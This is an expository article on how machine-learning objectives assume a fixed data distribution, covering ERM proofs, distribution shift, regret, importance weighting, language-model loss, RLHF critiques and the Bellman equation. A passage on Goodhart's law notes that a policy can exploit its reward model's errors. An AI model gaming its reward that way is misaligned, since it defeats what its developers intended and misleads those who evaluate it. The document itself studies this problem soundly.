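# Stationarity assumptions in machine-learning objectives, and what fails when the environment changes

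## What a training objective assumes about its data

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that use data to improve at a task. The developer usually chooses a large family of candidate programs and a training objective, which is a number that scores each candidate, rather than specifying the program's behaviour directly. An algorithm then searches the family for a program with a good score. Two objectives cover most of the field. Supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to label new inputs, minimises an average loss. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, maximises an average total reward.

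Both averages are taken over a probability distribution, which assigns probabilities to everything the program might encounter. In the standard theory, this distribution never changes, and both the training data and the data the finished program encounters come from it. In practice, spammers change their wording, hospital patients grow older, and a bank that charges risky borrowers more may push some of them into default. These changes raise the questions of how useful a good score on the standard objectives is and what could replace those objectives.

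### Expected loss and expected return

The supervised objective is the expected loss, also known as the risk:

R(h) = E[loss(h(X), Y)]

Here X is an input, such as an email, and Y is its correct label, such as "spam" or "not spam". The predictor is h, and h(X) is its guess. The loss function measures how bad a guess is, given the correct label. In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one, which makes R(h) the predictor's error rate. E stands for expectation, which here is the sum of the losses over every possible pair of input and label, each multiplied by the pair's probability.

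Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, write P for the distribution over these pairs and point out that nobody can compute R(h) without knowing P, which the learner does not. The learner can compute the average loss over n training examples:

R_emp(h) = (1/n) × [loss(h(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the h with the lowest R_emp. A classical proof that assumes a fixed P gives conditions under which the R of this h is also close to the lowest.

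The expectation E is defined only with respect to a distribution P, which the usual notation omits. A model's risk therefore depends on both the model and the data distribution. Suppose a spam filter misjudges 2% of newsletters and 20% of personal messages. In an office where 90% of emails are newsletters and the rest are personal, its error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. In an office with equal numbers of each, the same filter has an error rate of 11%.

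The objective in reinforcement learning is the expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The policy π is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state of the environment. The reward at step t is r_t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

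The distribution behind this E usually comes from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020, *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*). The expectation is over whole histories. A history's probability is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the probability that the policy π picks action a in state s and the probability p(s′|s, a) that this action leads to the next state s′. The policy therefore helps determine the distribution, unlike a predictor in the standard supervised setting. Because p has no time index, the same action in the same state leads to each next state with the same probability at step ten and at step ten million. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*,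 reject this assumption for any system meant to go on learning.

### Three assumptions and three coins

Using a good value of R(h) or J(π) to predict how one deployed system will perform assumes that the distribution is stable, that the sample is representative, and that the average describes what a single system will go through. Critics of the standard objectives often conflate these assumptions. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, warns against assuming "relaxed ergodicity", under which averaging over a system's possible behaviours now gives a good estimate of its future behaviour on almost every path. This combines two assumptions that coin tosses can distinguish: one about time, that present behaviour is a guide to future behaviour, and one about individuals, that the average is a guide to each path.

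A process is stationary if its probability law does not change over time, so a run of observations has the same probabilities whenever it begins. A coin would violate this if someone filed one face a little after every toss, so that toss number t landed heads with probability 0.5 + 0.001t. After 400 tosses, about 70% of the recorded results would be heads, but the next toss would have a 90% chance of heads. The recorded average would be correct for the past tosses but too low for the next one.

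Even a perfectly regular change in the data can cause errors if a predictor ignores time. In *Prospective Learning*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) consider a binary outcome that is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps. Over the long run, 0s and 1s are equally common, so a predictor that ignores the step number is wrong half the time. A predictor that guesses 0 at odd steps and 1 at even steps is wrong only 20% of the time.

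Whether a process is stationary also depends on how one describes it. The alternating process is stationary if one groups each odd step with the even step after it as a single observation. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a similar choice in reinforcement learning. A researcher can treat the environment's rules as changing, or treat them as fixed and attribute the apparent change to some part of the state that the agent cannot see.

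Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. A player draws one blindly and tosses it forever. Before the draw, every toss has the same 50% chance of heads, so the process is stationary. Yet in the long run the player will see heads either 20% or 80% of the time, never half. If each toss costs 0.45 and pays 1 on heads, the expected gain is 0.05 per toss, but the player will average either a gain of 0.35 or a loss of 0.25, depending on the draw. The expected value is therefore the right guide for a company that holds thousands of such games, but not for a person who holds one.

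The property missing here is ergodicity. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, define it for rewards by comparing two averages. The ensemble average is taken at a fixed time step over more and more parallel runs, and the time average is taken along a single run over more and more steps. The reward process is ergodic if the two limits agree, with probability one, for every time step and every run. A weaker, asymptotic version compares them after the process has settled down. Their example is a delivery robot that its owner might send to a small town or a big city, where the risk of destruction differs. A policy that maximises the average over both places may not be the best policy in either. Rewards that multiply from step to step break ergodicity in another way. They consider it an open question how discounting fits into this picture.

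The remaining assumption, that the training data represent the cases the model will face, can fail even when nothing changes. Someone might toss coin A ten thousand times, record every result correctly, and then bet on coin B. Even if neither coin's bias ever changes, the record doesn't represent coin B, and a longer one would only give a more precise estimate of coin A's bias. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give drug discovery as a practical example. Testing whether a compound is useful takes expensive laboratory work, so few compounds have labels. People chose those few deliberately, so a model trained on them learns about the kind of compound that people choose to test.

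Each failure needs a different remedy. With the filed coin, recent tosses are more informative than old ones. With the coin from the bag, old tosses stay as informative as new ones, and a few dozen are enough to tell a 20% coin from an 80% one. The bettor on coin B needs to see some tosses of coin B.

Learning theory usually secures both stability and representativeness by assuming that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that each data point is drawn separately from the same distribution, and that future data come from it too. The coin from the bag violates independence. After one head, the chance of a second is 68%, because the first head is evidence about which coin was drawn. *Ensuring Learning Guarantees on Concept Drift Detection with Statistical Learning Theory* (2020) lists five conditions behind the classical guarantees and treats three as true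 of most real-world problems: noisy labels, no presumption about the form of the distribution, and a distribution that is unknown at the time of training. The other two, independent sampling and a fixed distribution, can fail.

De Silva and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption "neither testable nor believed to be true in practice". The first half is too strong, since a statistical test can reject the assumption for data already collected. But no test on past data can confirm that it will hold for the future data the system has to work on.

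### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution behind a system's training or test data and the distribution of the data it receives in use. The filed coin and the bet on coin B are both examples, and a drop in accuracy alone is not enough to tell which kind of shift caused it.

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the distribution changes. The joint probability of an input x and a label y equals p(x) × p(y|x), the probability of the input times the probability of the label given that input. It also equals p(y) × p(x|y). Each kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other fixed.

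| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example in a spam filter's mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs, p(x) | Labels given inputs | More personal messages arrive and fewer newsletters |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | Labels, p(y) | Inputs given labels | Spam doubles its share of the mail but looks as it did before |
| Concept shift | Labels given inputs | Inputs, p(x) | A form of invoice that honest firms used now comes from fraudsters |

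Real changes are seldom purely of one kind, and a change in what spam looks like usually changes the inputs too. The terminology is also unsettled. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, "virtual drift" for a change in p(x) and "real drift" for a change in p(y|x). They note that detecting a change in the inputs doesn't require labels, but detecting a change in the relation between inputs and labels typically does. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case, a two-class task in which p(y|x) becomes 1 − p(y|x). A predictor that was right 95% of the time is then right 5% of the time, even though the inputs look the same as before.

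Shifts also differ in their timing. An abrupt shift has a change point, when one distribution replaces another. In a gradual shift, as Cerqueira and colleagues use the term, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and more and more observations come from the new one. In an incremental shift, a single distribution moves continuously through intermediate forms. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) mentions that some researchers treat incremental change as a kind of gradual change. This is reasonable for coin tosses, where using a new coin on a growing share of tosses produces the same statistics as filing down the old one. The two differ for emails, because a few fraudsters adopting a new trick outright do not produce the same messages as all fraudsters altering their messages slightly. "Drift" here covers both forms.

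A recurring shift brings back an earlier distribution, as the seasons do, so a system that has forgotten what it learned from that distribution has to learn it again. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) observes that old experience can mislead a system after a change and become useful again when the earlier conditions return. It also distinguishes changes the system is told about from changes it has to infer.

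Finally, shifts differ by cause. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) separates exogenous shifts, which come from outside the deployed model, from endogenous shifts, which result from decisions based on its output. The ageing of a hospital's patients is an exogenous shift. If the hospital uses a model to triage patients and this changes who arrives and when, that is an endogenous covariate shift. If a model flags patients at high risk of readmission and staff then prevent the readmission, the relation between patients' features and the outcome changes, which is an endogenous concept shift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls change induced by a model's predictions "performative drift" and all other change "intrinsic drift", and notes that one system can undergo both at once.

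### Static and dynamic regret

Once the distribution can move, expected loss is no longer a single number, and theorists often compare a learner with some alternative course of action on the same sequence of events. The difference in loss is the learner's regret. Write f_t(x) for the loss of choice x in round t, and x_t for the choice that the learner actually made. Then

static regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − min_u Σ f_t(u)

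dynamic regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ min_u f_t(u)

where each sum runs over all the rounds. The formulas differ only in the position of the minimum. Static regret subtracts the loss of the one fixed choice u that would have done best over all the rounds, and dynamic regret subtracts the loss of the best choice in each round.

Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails, tails, and each wrong guess adds 1 to the loss. One learner guesses heads first, then repeats the previous result.

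| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Heads | Heads | Tails | Tails | |
| Learner's guess | Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails | 1 |
| Best fixed guess | Heads | Heads | Heads | Heads | 2 |
| Best guess in each round | Heads | Heads | Tails | Tails | 0 |

The learner's static regret is 1 − 2 = −1 and its dynamic regret is 1 − 0 = 1. Static regret can be negative because, as *Distributed Dynamic Associative Memory via Online Convex Optimization* (2025) notes, an adaptive learner in a changing environment can beat the best fixed solution, even though that solution is chosen with all the data in hindsight. A learner that guesses heads every time has a static regret of 0, which would normally count as a perfect result, but a dynamic regret of 2.

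*Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* (2023) credits Zinkevich's 2003 work with a more general form of dynamic regret, which allows comparison with any sequence of choices. Static regret is the special case in which every choice in the sequence is the same.

Dynamic regret can grow through bad luck even when the environment never changes. When a learner predicts tosses of a fair coin, the best guess in each round is whatever the coin showed, so every learner falls behind by about half a point per toss. Using each round's expected loss instead of its realised loss removes the effect of luck. But no learner can keep up with an environment that can change without limit, so guarantees tend to come with a variation budget, a bound on the total change over the period. *Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs* (2026), for example, adds up the largest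 change in value from each round to the next and assumes that the sum stays below a known limit.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The result about the coins in the bag is certain because it is derived mathematically, but it is only about those coins. Whether a delivery robot or a bank is in a similar position is a factual question that we cannot answer with more algebra.

A proof covers every case in which its assumptions hold. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017) argues that the usual assumptions, such as independence or stationarity, tend to be "assumptions of convenience", which theorists adopt because they simplify the analysis. When such an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the system may still work. For example, a spam filter that judged every type of message correctly would remain accurate under any covariate shift. Showing that a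 method must fail somewhere requires a separate proof, though a single counterexample can be enough. De Silva and colleagues' alternating process is a counterexample proving that a predictor that ignores time cannot always do better than chance.

Experiments let a researcher introduce a change at a known moment and measure what happens, but realistic ones are hard to build. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that artificial data streams have known change points but simplified dynamics, while in real data nobody usually knows whether or when the distribution changed. They therefore shuffle a real data set to break up any drift already in it, then inject a change at a random point. This keeps much of the complexity of real data and gives the experimenter a known change point to score against. The shuffling also destroys seasonal and other patterns in time, so the test concerns a change the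 researchers designed, in data that has lost its original order.

When a deployed system is observed, the shift and the harm are real, but the cause is often uncertain. If a hospital model's accuracy falls over a year, the patients may have changed, the staff may have started to act on its predictions, or the original sample may never have resembled this hospital's patients. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison, such as a similar hospital without the model or labelled records from before its introduction, and many deployments have neither.

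## Where supervised learning needs a fixed distribution

The proof that a predictor chosen by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) will also do well on new data combines algebra that holds for any data with a claim that averages over past data approach averages over future data. That claim holds only if past and future data come from the same distribution.

### The proof that ERM works

Let h* be the predictor in the family with the lowest risk R, and ĥ the one with the lowest training loss R_emp. The excess risk, R(ĥ) − R(h*), is what the learner loses by having to choose on the basis of training data. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, splits it into three terms:

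R(ĥ) − R(h*) = [R(ĥ) − R_emp(ĥ)] + [R_emp(ĥ) − R_emp(h*)] + [R_emp(h*) − R(h*)]

Let Δ be the largest gap between R and R_emp across the predictors in the family. Each outer bracket is the difference between one predictor's risk and its training loss, so neither can exceed Δ. The middle bracket is at most zero because no predictor in the family has a lower training loss than ĥ. The excess risk is therefore at most 2Δ. If every candidate's training error is within one percentage point of its true error rate, the true error rate of ERM's choice is within two points of the best candidate's.

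It remains to show that Δ is small. For a single predictor chosen in advance, with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap of ε or more after n examples:

P(|R_emp(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 examples, the probability that a single candidate has a gap of 0.03 or more is at most about 3 in 100 million. But ERM searches all the candidates for the one with the lowest training loss, so the proof has to show that every gap is likely to be small at once. With 1,000 candidates, the probability that at least one gap is too large is at most 1,000 times that bound, or about 3 in 100,000. For infinite families, the proof uses a measure of flexibility instead of a count, usually the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

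Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example of the problem with a family of predictors that is too flexible. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. A predictor that stores the training labels and answers +1 for every other input has zero training loss but is wrong on half of all new inputs. If the family contains such a predictor for every possible training set, Δ never falls below one half, however much data the learner has.

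The fixed distribution enters through Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality assumes that each training example has an expected loss of exactly R(h), which is true if the examples come from the distribution that defines R. Suppose instead that the training data come from an old distribution and R refers to a new one. Training losses then approach R_old, the risk under the old distribution, and

Δ ≤ (largest gap between R_emp and R_old) + (largest gap between R_old and R)

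More old data shrinks the gap between R_emp and R_old but does not affect the gap between R_old and R. The excess risk is still at most 2Δ, but Δ no longer goes to zero. Kruijssen therefore restricts his theorem to distributions that do not change over time. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that the standard theory has no time parameter and ignores the order of the training examples.

ERM can still select a good predictor after the distribution changes, unless the change affects which predictor is best. If the labels merely become noisier, for example, every predictor's expected squared loss rises by the same amount, so the best predictor under the old distribution is still the best.

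Theorists have been more willing to drop independence than stationarity. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) describes a line of work that replaces independence with "mixing" conditions, under which observations far apart in time are nearly independent. This work still assumes stationarity, and its results are similar to those for i.i.d. data. Results for learners that update as the distribution drifts usually bound regret instead of excess risk.

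### Random held-out tests repeat the assumption

Developers seldom rely on these bounds. They set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest and measure the error on the part set aside. Because the predictor is fixed before it is tested, Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor applies, however flexible the family was. The predictor that memorised its training labels would do badly on this test. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data by splitting them into, say, ten random parts, training ten times with a different part left out, and averaging the ten test errors. But both procedures estimate the risk under the distribution that produced the old data.

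Suppose a program must predict the next value in a series using a single number. Of 1,000 past values, the first 900 scatter around a mean of 0 and the last 100 around a mean of 1. The next value will also come from the distribution with mean 1. Under squared loss, ERM picks the average of the past values, which is about 0.1. Ignoring small sampling errors, the table lists each prediction's error above the noise, which is the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean.

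| | Trained on | Prediction | Error above the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out test | Random part of the 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 |
| Test on the latest 100 | First 900 | 0 | 1² = 1 |
| The next value | All 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9² = 0.81 |

The random test understates the true error by a factor of nine because nine-tenths of its values come from a distribution that no longer applies. Cross-validation also gives an error estimate of 0.09.

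The test on the latest values comes much closer to the true error. It overestimates the error because the program it evaluates was trained on none of the new values, while the finished program was trained on 100 of them. The estimate is also close partly because of when the mean moved. If the mean had moved only after the thousandth value, the test on the latest 100 would have given an error of 0, while the true error would have been 1. A chronological test relies on the change between training and testing being similar to the change between testing and use.

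Random test splits can overstate how well a model will perform on later data. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025), a case study on reducing false alarms, criticises the common practice of treating performance on a random test set as valid for future data, and recommends at least testing on the most recent data. In *SEROA* (2026), three models that identify the service behind encrypted network traffic all had macro-F1 scores (which weight every class equally) above 90% on a random split and about 75% on a chronological one. The paper also compares the features of the training and test data directly, and the results support drift as an explanation. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025), also on network traffic, found a smaller gap. Random splitting raised measured accuracy by at least 3.5% compared with training on one week and testing on the next three.

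The amount by which random splits overstate performance varies, so no fixed discount would correct for it. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested three models that predict clicks on advertisements, measuring AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one. With one start date, random splits overstated AUC by about 0.014 for all three models. With another, the difference was below 0.001, but the random split still showed only about half of one model's calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual click rates.

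A random split can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) compared models that predict how content spreads from user to user. Using a chronological split instead changed which model ranked first on one of four data sets, and changed the order of the runners-up on the other three. Drift may not explain all of these changes, since the same users can appear in both the training and the test data.

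Testing on the latest data keeps them out of training, where they are often the most useful. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) proposes training right up to the test period and choosing between models using validation data that are about as far in time from the training data as the test data are. Compared with an earlier chronological protocol, this split improved performance by 2.18% on average, and random validation splits improved it by 2.17%. Random splits made the scores much less stable, raising their standard deviation by 154%, compared with 17% for the proposed split.

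### Correcting for a known shift in the inputs

A developer who knows how the new inputs differ from the old ones can sometimes correct for it. The standard method is importance weighting, which *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) and most other work on the subject trace to Shimodaira (2000). It gives each training example a weight equal to a density ratio:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

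The learner then minimises the weighted average loss (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ). Because p_old(x) × w(x) = p_new(x), this weighted average over old data has the same expected value as an ordinary average over new data.

The earlier spam filter has error rates of 2% on newsletters and 20% on personal messages. If all the labelled emails come from the office where 90% of mail is newsletters, the developer can predict the filter's error rate in the office with equal numbers of both types by giving newsletters a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and personal messages a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% ≈ 11%, which is the filter's true error rate in the second office. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) mentions an extension that applies such weights to cross-validation, so they can correct a test as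 well as the training objective.

The calculation uses the same error rates, 2% and 20%, in both offices. More generally, importance weighting needs p(y|x) to stay the same, because the weights change how much each input counts but not which labels go with it. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ demographically but whose symptoms relate to disease in the same way.

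This condition is often hard to defend. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) used records from a private employment agency to estimate Japanese labour statistics, including how many people got a pay rise of more than 10% when they changed jobs. The researchers had too little information about each person to assume that similar people in the agency's records and in a government survey had the same chance of such a rise, so they assumed that the two chances differed by a constant factor. This assumption is weaker, but it still concerns people whose outcomes the agency never recorded.

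Under label shift, the weights must depend on the label instead. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) studies this case, where the weight is the ratio p_new(y)/p_old(y). The developer therefore needs to know which kind of shift has occurred before choosing the weights.

Importance weighting also needs overlap, meaning that every input possible under the new distribution was also possible under the old one. If the second office receives calendar invitations and the first never did, p_old(x) is zero for an invitation and the ratio is undefined. Reweighting newsletters and personal messages can't show how the filter treats invitations.

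Thin overlap also makes the weighted estimate unstable. If personal messages made up only 0.1% of the old mail, each would have a weight of 500, and in a sample of 10,000 emails about ten personal messages would carry half the total weight. One mislabelled message among them could noticeably change the result. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses raising the weights to a power below 1, which makes the estimate steadier but leaves some of the shift uncorrected. The best power depends on things the developer does not know, such as how severe the shift is and how noisy the labels are.

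*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) reports simulations in which unweighted training on the old data sometimes beat weighted training, even when the true density ratio was known. If the family of candidate predictors contains one that is right for every input, that predictor is best under both distributions, and weighting only adds variance. Weighting helps most when every candidate is wrong on some inputs, because the best choice then depends on which inputs matter more.

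The greater difficulty in a changing environment is that the developer needs a sample of new inputs to estimate the ratio. A company expanding to a second office can collect a sample there, but it can't collect next year's emails in advance. Adding the date as an input doesn't help, because no training example has a future date, so the training inputs and future inputs don't overlap.

### What a language model's loss measures

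Language models are trained by ERM too. The input is a stretch of text and the label is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gives the correct token a probability q, its loss is −log q. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) splits the expected loss, called cross-entropy, into two parts:

expected loss = entropy + excess entropy

Entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, and excess entropy is the extra expected loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. If a sentence can continue with either of two words, each with a true probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. A model that gives the words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.5 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.74 bits, so its excess entropy is 0.74 bits. One cannot tell from the loss alone how much of it is excess.

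Computing the average loss on a given collection of text requires no assumption about how language behaves. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), for example, measured 2.56 nats per token on one corpus. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit, so 2.56 nats is the uncertainty of a choice among about 13 equally likely tokens.

Researchers need assumptions to treat such a number as a property of language in general. They usually want the entropy rate, which is the uncertainty per token in an endless stream of text and a lower bound on any model's long-run loss. The Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem shows that if a source is stationary and ergodic, the average of −log p along one long text approaches the entropy rate, where p is the source's own probability. *Contrastive Entropy* (2016) invokes the theorem to justify estimating a model's cross-entropy from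 a single long sequence. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) also assumes that language is stationary and ergodic. It concludes that the best models of the time, with a loss of about 4.55 bits per word on one benchmark, were at least 0.89 bits per word above the entropy rate.

Stationarity fails if the probability of a phrase depends on when someone writes it, as it does for the name of a new politician. A model can then have a higher loss on next year's text than on text from its training period. Ergodicity can fail even if language never changes, because a text tends to keep its subject. Suppose half of all documents are legal forms with an entropy of 1 bit per token and half are poems with 3 bits. The average over documents is 2 bits, but no single document's average approaches 2 bits, however long it is. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*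 (2017) considers the hypothesis that language is strongly nonergodic, so that no finite description can specify the persistent topic of an endless text. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that a language model's output process is nonergodic by definition if the model can emit an end-of-text token after which nothing else follows. Researchers still rely on some of these assumptions. For example, *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) treats model output as a stationary source to estimate its entropy rate.

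These assumptions matter most in forecasts. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* uses scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it, to estimate how much training a model would need before an expert could not distinguish a long stretch of its output from a human's. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* derives a similar link between loss and distinguishability, and assumes that the human speaker is ergodic. The link is based on the excess entropy, which is also the average evidence per token, in human text, that a human wrote it. If the excess is 0.01 bits per token, a judge who wants odds of 100 to 1, or 6.6 bits, needs about 660 tokens. If the conversation turns to events after the model's training and the excess rises to 0.05 bits, the judge needs only about 130. A forecast based on the loss on old text would still give 660. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative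 AI*, which introduced the approach, calls it very speculative and says it will most likely prove useless for its purpose.

### Learning from observed human preferences

After learning to predict text, many language models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an ordinary supervised predictor with human judgements as its labels, so everything above about samples and distributions applies to it.

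Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that developers should avoid training on observed preferences where they can. Such training presumes a well-defined population whose preferences count and a representative sample of it. Raters are largely self-selected, people who decline to take part may differ from those who agree, and raters may favour whichever answer they see first. These biases do not shrink as the sample grows. A developer who makes no explicit assumption about the population implicitly assumes that the sample is all that matters.

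Users' preferences may change over time, partly because a language model's earlier answers can shape what its users later consider a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) implicitly treats preferences as fixed, so even a perfectly representative sample of last year's users could misrepresent what users prefer now.

Their alternatives follow from two distinctions. They call alignment "empirical" if its target is observed human behaviour and "prescriptive" if its target is a set of axioms stated in advance. They call it "forward" if it happens during training and "backward" if it happens during or after deployment.

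| | Empirical | Prescriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Train on human comparisons (opposed) | Train on explicit principles or rule-based rewards (favoured) |
| Backward | Inspect and explain the trained model, then correct it (favoured) | Impose explicit rules on the deployed system (favoured) |

The case for axioms is that people often agree with a principle and then violate it. Most people accept that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, yet experiments regularly find people who choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A model that imitates these choices learns the same inconsistency. A questionnaire that assumes the principle can instead infer the preference for A over C from the other two answers.

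Rodemann and colleagues support their view by comparing two methods of generating text from the language model GPT2-XL, DoubleExp and contrastive search. DoubleExp scored higher (87 to 83) on MAUVE, an empirical metric of how closely generated text resembles a sample of human-written text. Contrastive search scored higher (90 to 82) on QText, a prescriptive metric that combines coherence and diversity. Human evaluators also preferred contrastive search, by 66% for coherence and 59% for fluency with ties split evenly. But most of the fluency judgements were ties, and the comparison covers only two methods on an old model. MAUVE also measures resemblance to human writing, which isn't the same as what readers like.

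The strongest reply to their argument, which they state themselves, is that prescriptive rules also need testing against what people actually want, or they may drift away from practical concerns. They answer that observed judgements are not a neutral standard and should serve only as a secondary check. Yet their own experiment uses human ratings to decide which metric is better, which is the kind of evidence they want to treat as secondary. Axioms have a clear advantage where nearly everyone accepts them on reflection, as with the rule against circular preferences. On contested questions, someone has to choose the axioms, which again raises the problem of whose views count. A written rule can also go out of date, although it is at least easy to inspect.

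### The specified objective and the intended one

A representative sample from an unchanging population would still leave the question of whether the objective measures what the developer wants. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, keep this problem apart from the sampling problem by distinguishing three functions that score a trained model:

| Function | What it scores | Source of the gap from the row above |
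|---|---|---|
| G, the intended goal | Everything the developer wants, including what nobody wrote down | |
| M, the population objective | The specified objective, over the situations the model will meet in use | Misspecification |
| M̃, the empirical objective | The same specified objective, over the training data or simulator | The sample differs from the population |

A recommendation system that maximises clicks when its developer wants satisfied users has a gap between the developer's goal, G, and the objective over the population, M. More data on clicks will not close this gap. If the click data come from last year's users, there is also a gap between M and M̃, the objective measured on the data. The population here is what the model meets after deployment, so the second gap combines chance variation in a finite sample with any shift in the distribution.

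They also criticise what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, that a trained model achieves the best possible value of the population objective. They split the shortfall into three errors, which differ from the three terms in the ERM proof. Approximation error arises because no model in the family is ideal, estimation error because the learner has only the empirical distribution, and optimisation error because the training algorithm stops before it finds the model with the lowest training loss. The 2Δ bound applies only to the estimation error. The optimisation error can be negative, although they say that none of the three can be. Stopping early can prevent a model from memorising its training data and so give it a lower risk than the model with the lowest training loss.

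Their larger argument concerns Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Among all the models that a training process might produce, those with extremely high scores on M̃ may score highly because they are good or because the discrepancy M̃ − G is large. If extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme quality, most of the top scorers have misleading scores. The mathematical results they cite distinguish three cases. Further optimisation still helps in the benign case, becomes useless in the weak case, and makes the model worse by the developer's standards in the strong case. The strong case can occur when a policy exploits the errors of its reward model.

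Maier and colleagues conclude that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers should therefore limit how hard they optimise. This conclusion goes further than the theorems, which cover specific families of distributions. Because nobody can write G down, nobody can measure how common extreme discrepancies are. That is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the strong case is typical.

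A perfect score can also conceal a gap between sample and population. Maier and colleagues mention image classifiers that learn to associate insects with foliage and fail when an insect appears against another background. On photographs taken in gardens, such a classifier may do as well as one that has learned what insects look like. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that neural networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in quite different ways, so standard testing cannot establish how they will behave in new settings. If the distribution never changed, the difference between the two classifiers would be harmless, because neither would encounter an insect against an unfamiliar background.

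## Where reinforcement learning needs a fixed environment

In reinforcement learning, the transition probabilities and rewards of a Markov decision process (MDP) have the same role as the distribution P in supervised learning. Most algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it. In general, one set of values solves this equation at every step only if the transitions and rewards stay the same.

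### The Bellman equation

Let G_t be the return from step t onwards, r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …. Everything after r_t is γ times the return from step t+1, so

G_t = r_t + γG_(t+1)

The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return of an agent that is in s and follows the policy π. Write r(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in state s. Taking the expectation of both sides gives the Bellman equation:

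V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) × [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)]

The V on the left is an expected return from step t, and the V on the right is an expected return from step t+1. They are the same function because an agent that reaches s′ faces the same future whenever it gets there. If p or r changes over time, each step needs its own values:

V_t(s) = Σ_a π_t(a|s) × [r_t(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p_t(s′|s, a) V_(t+1)(s′)]

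Suppose a machine pays 1 at every step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. With one state and no choices, its value satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. If the machine has only ten payments left, its value is 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 6.5, and with one payment left it is 1, so no single number is right at every step. A deadline has the same effect even if the environment's rules never change, because the value of a state depends on how much time remains. Some changes leave every value the same, such as two equally good routes swapping places, but a designer can't assume a change will be of this kind.

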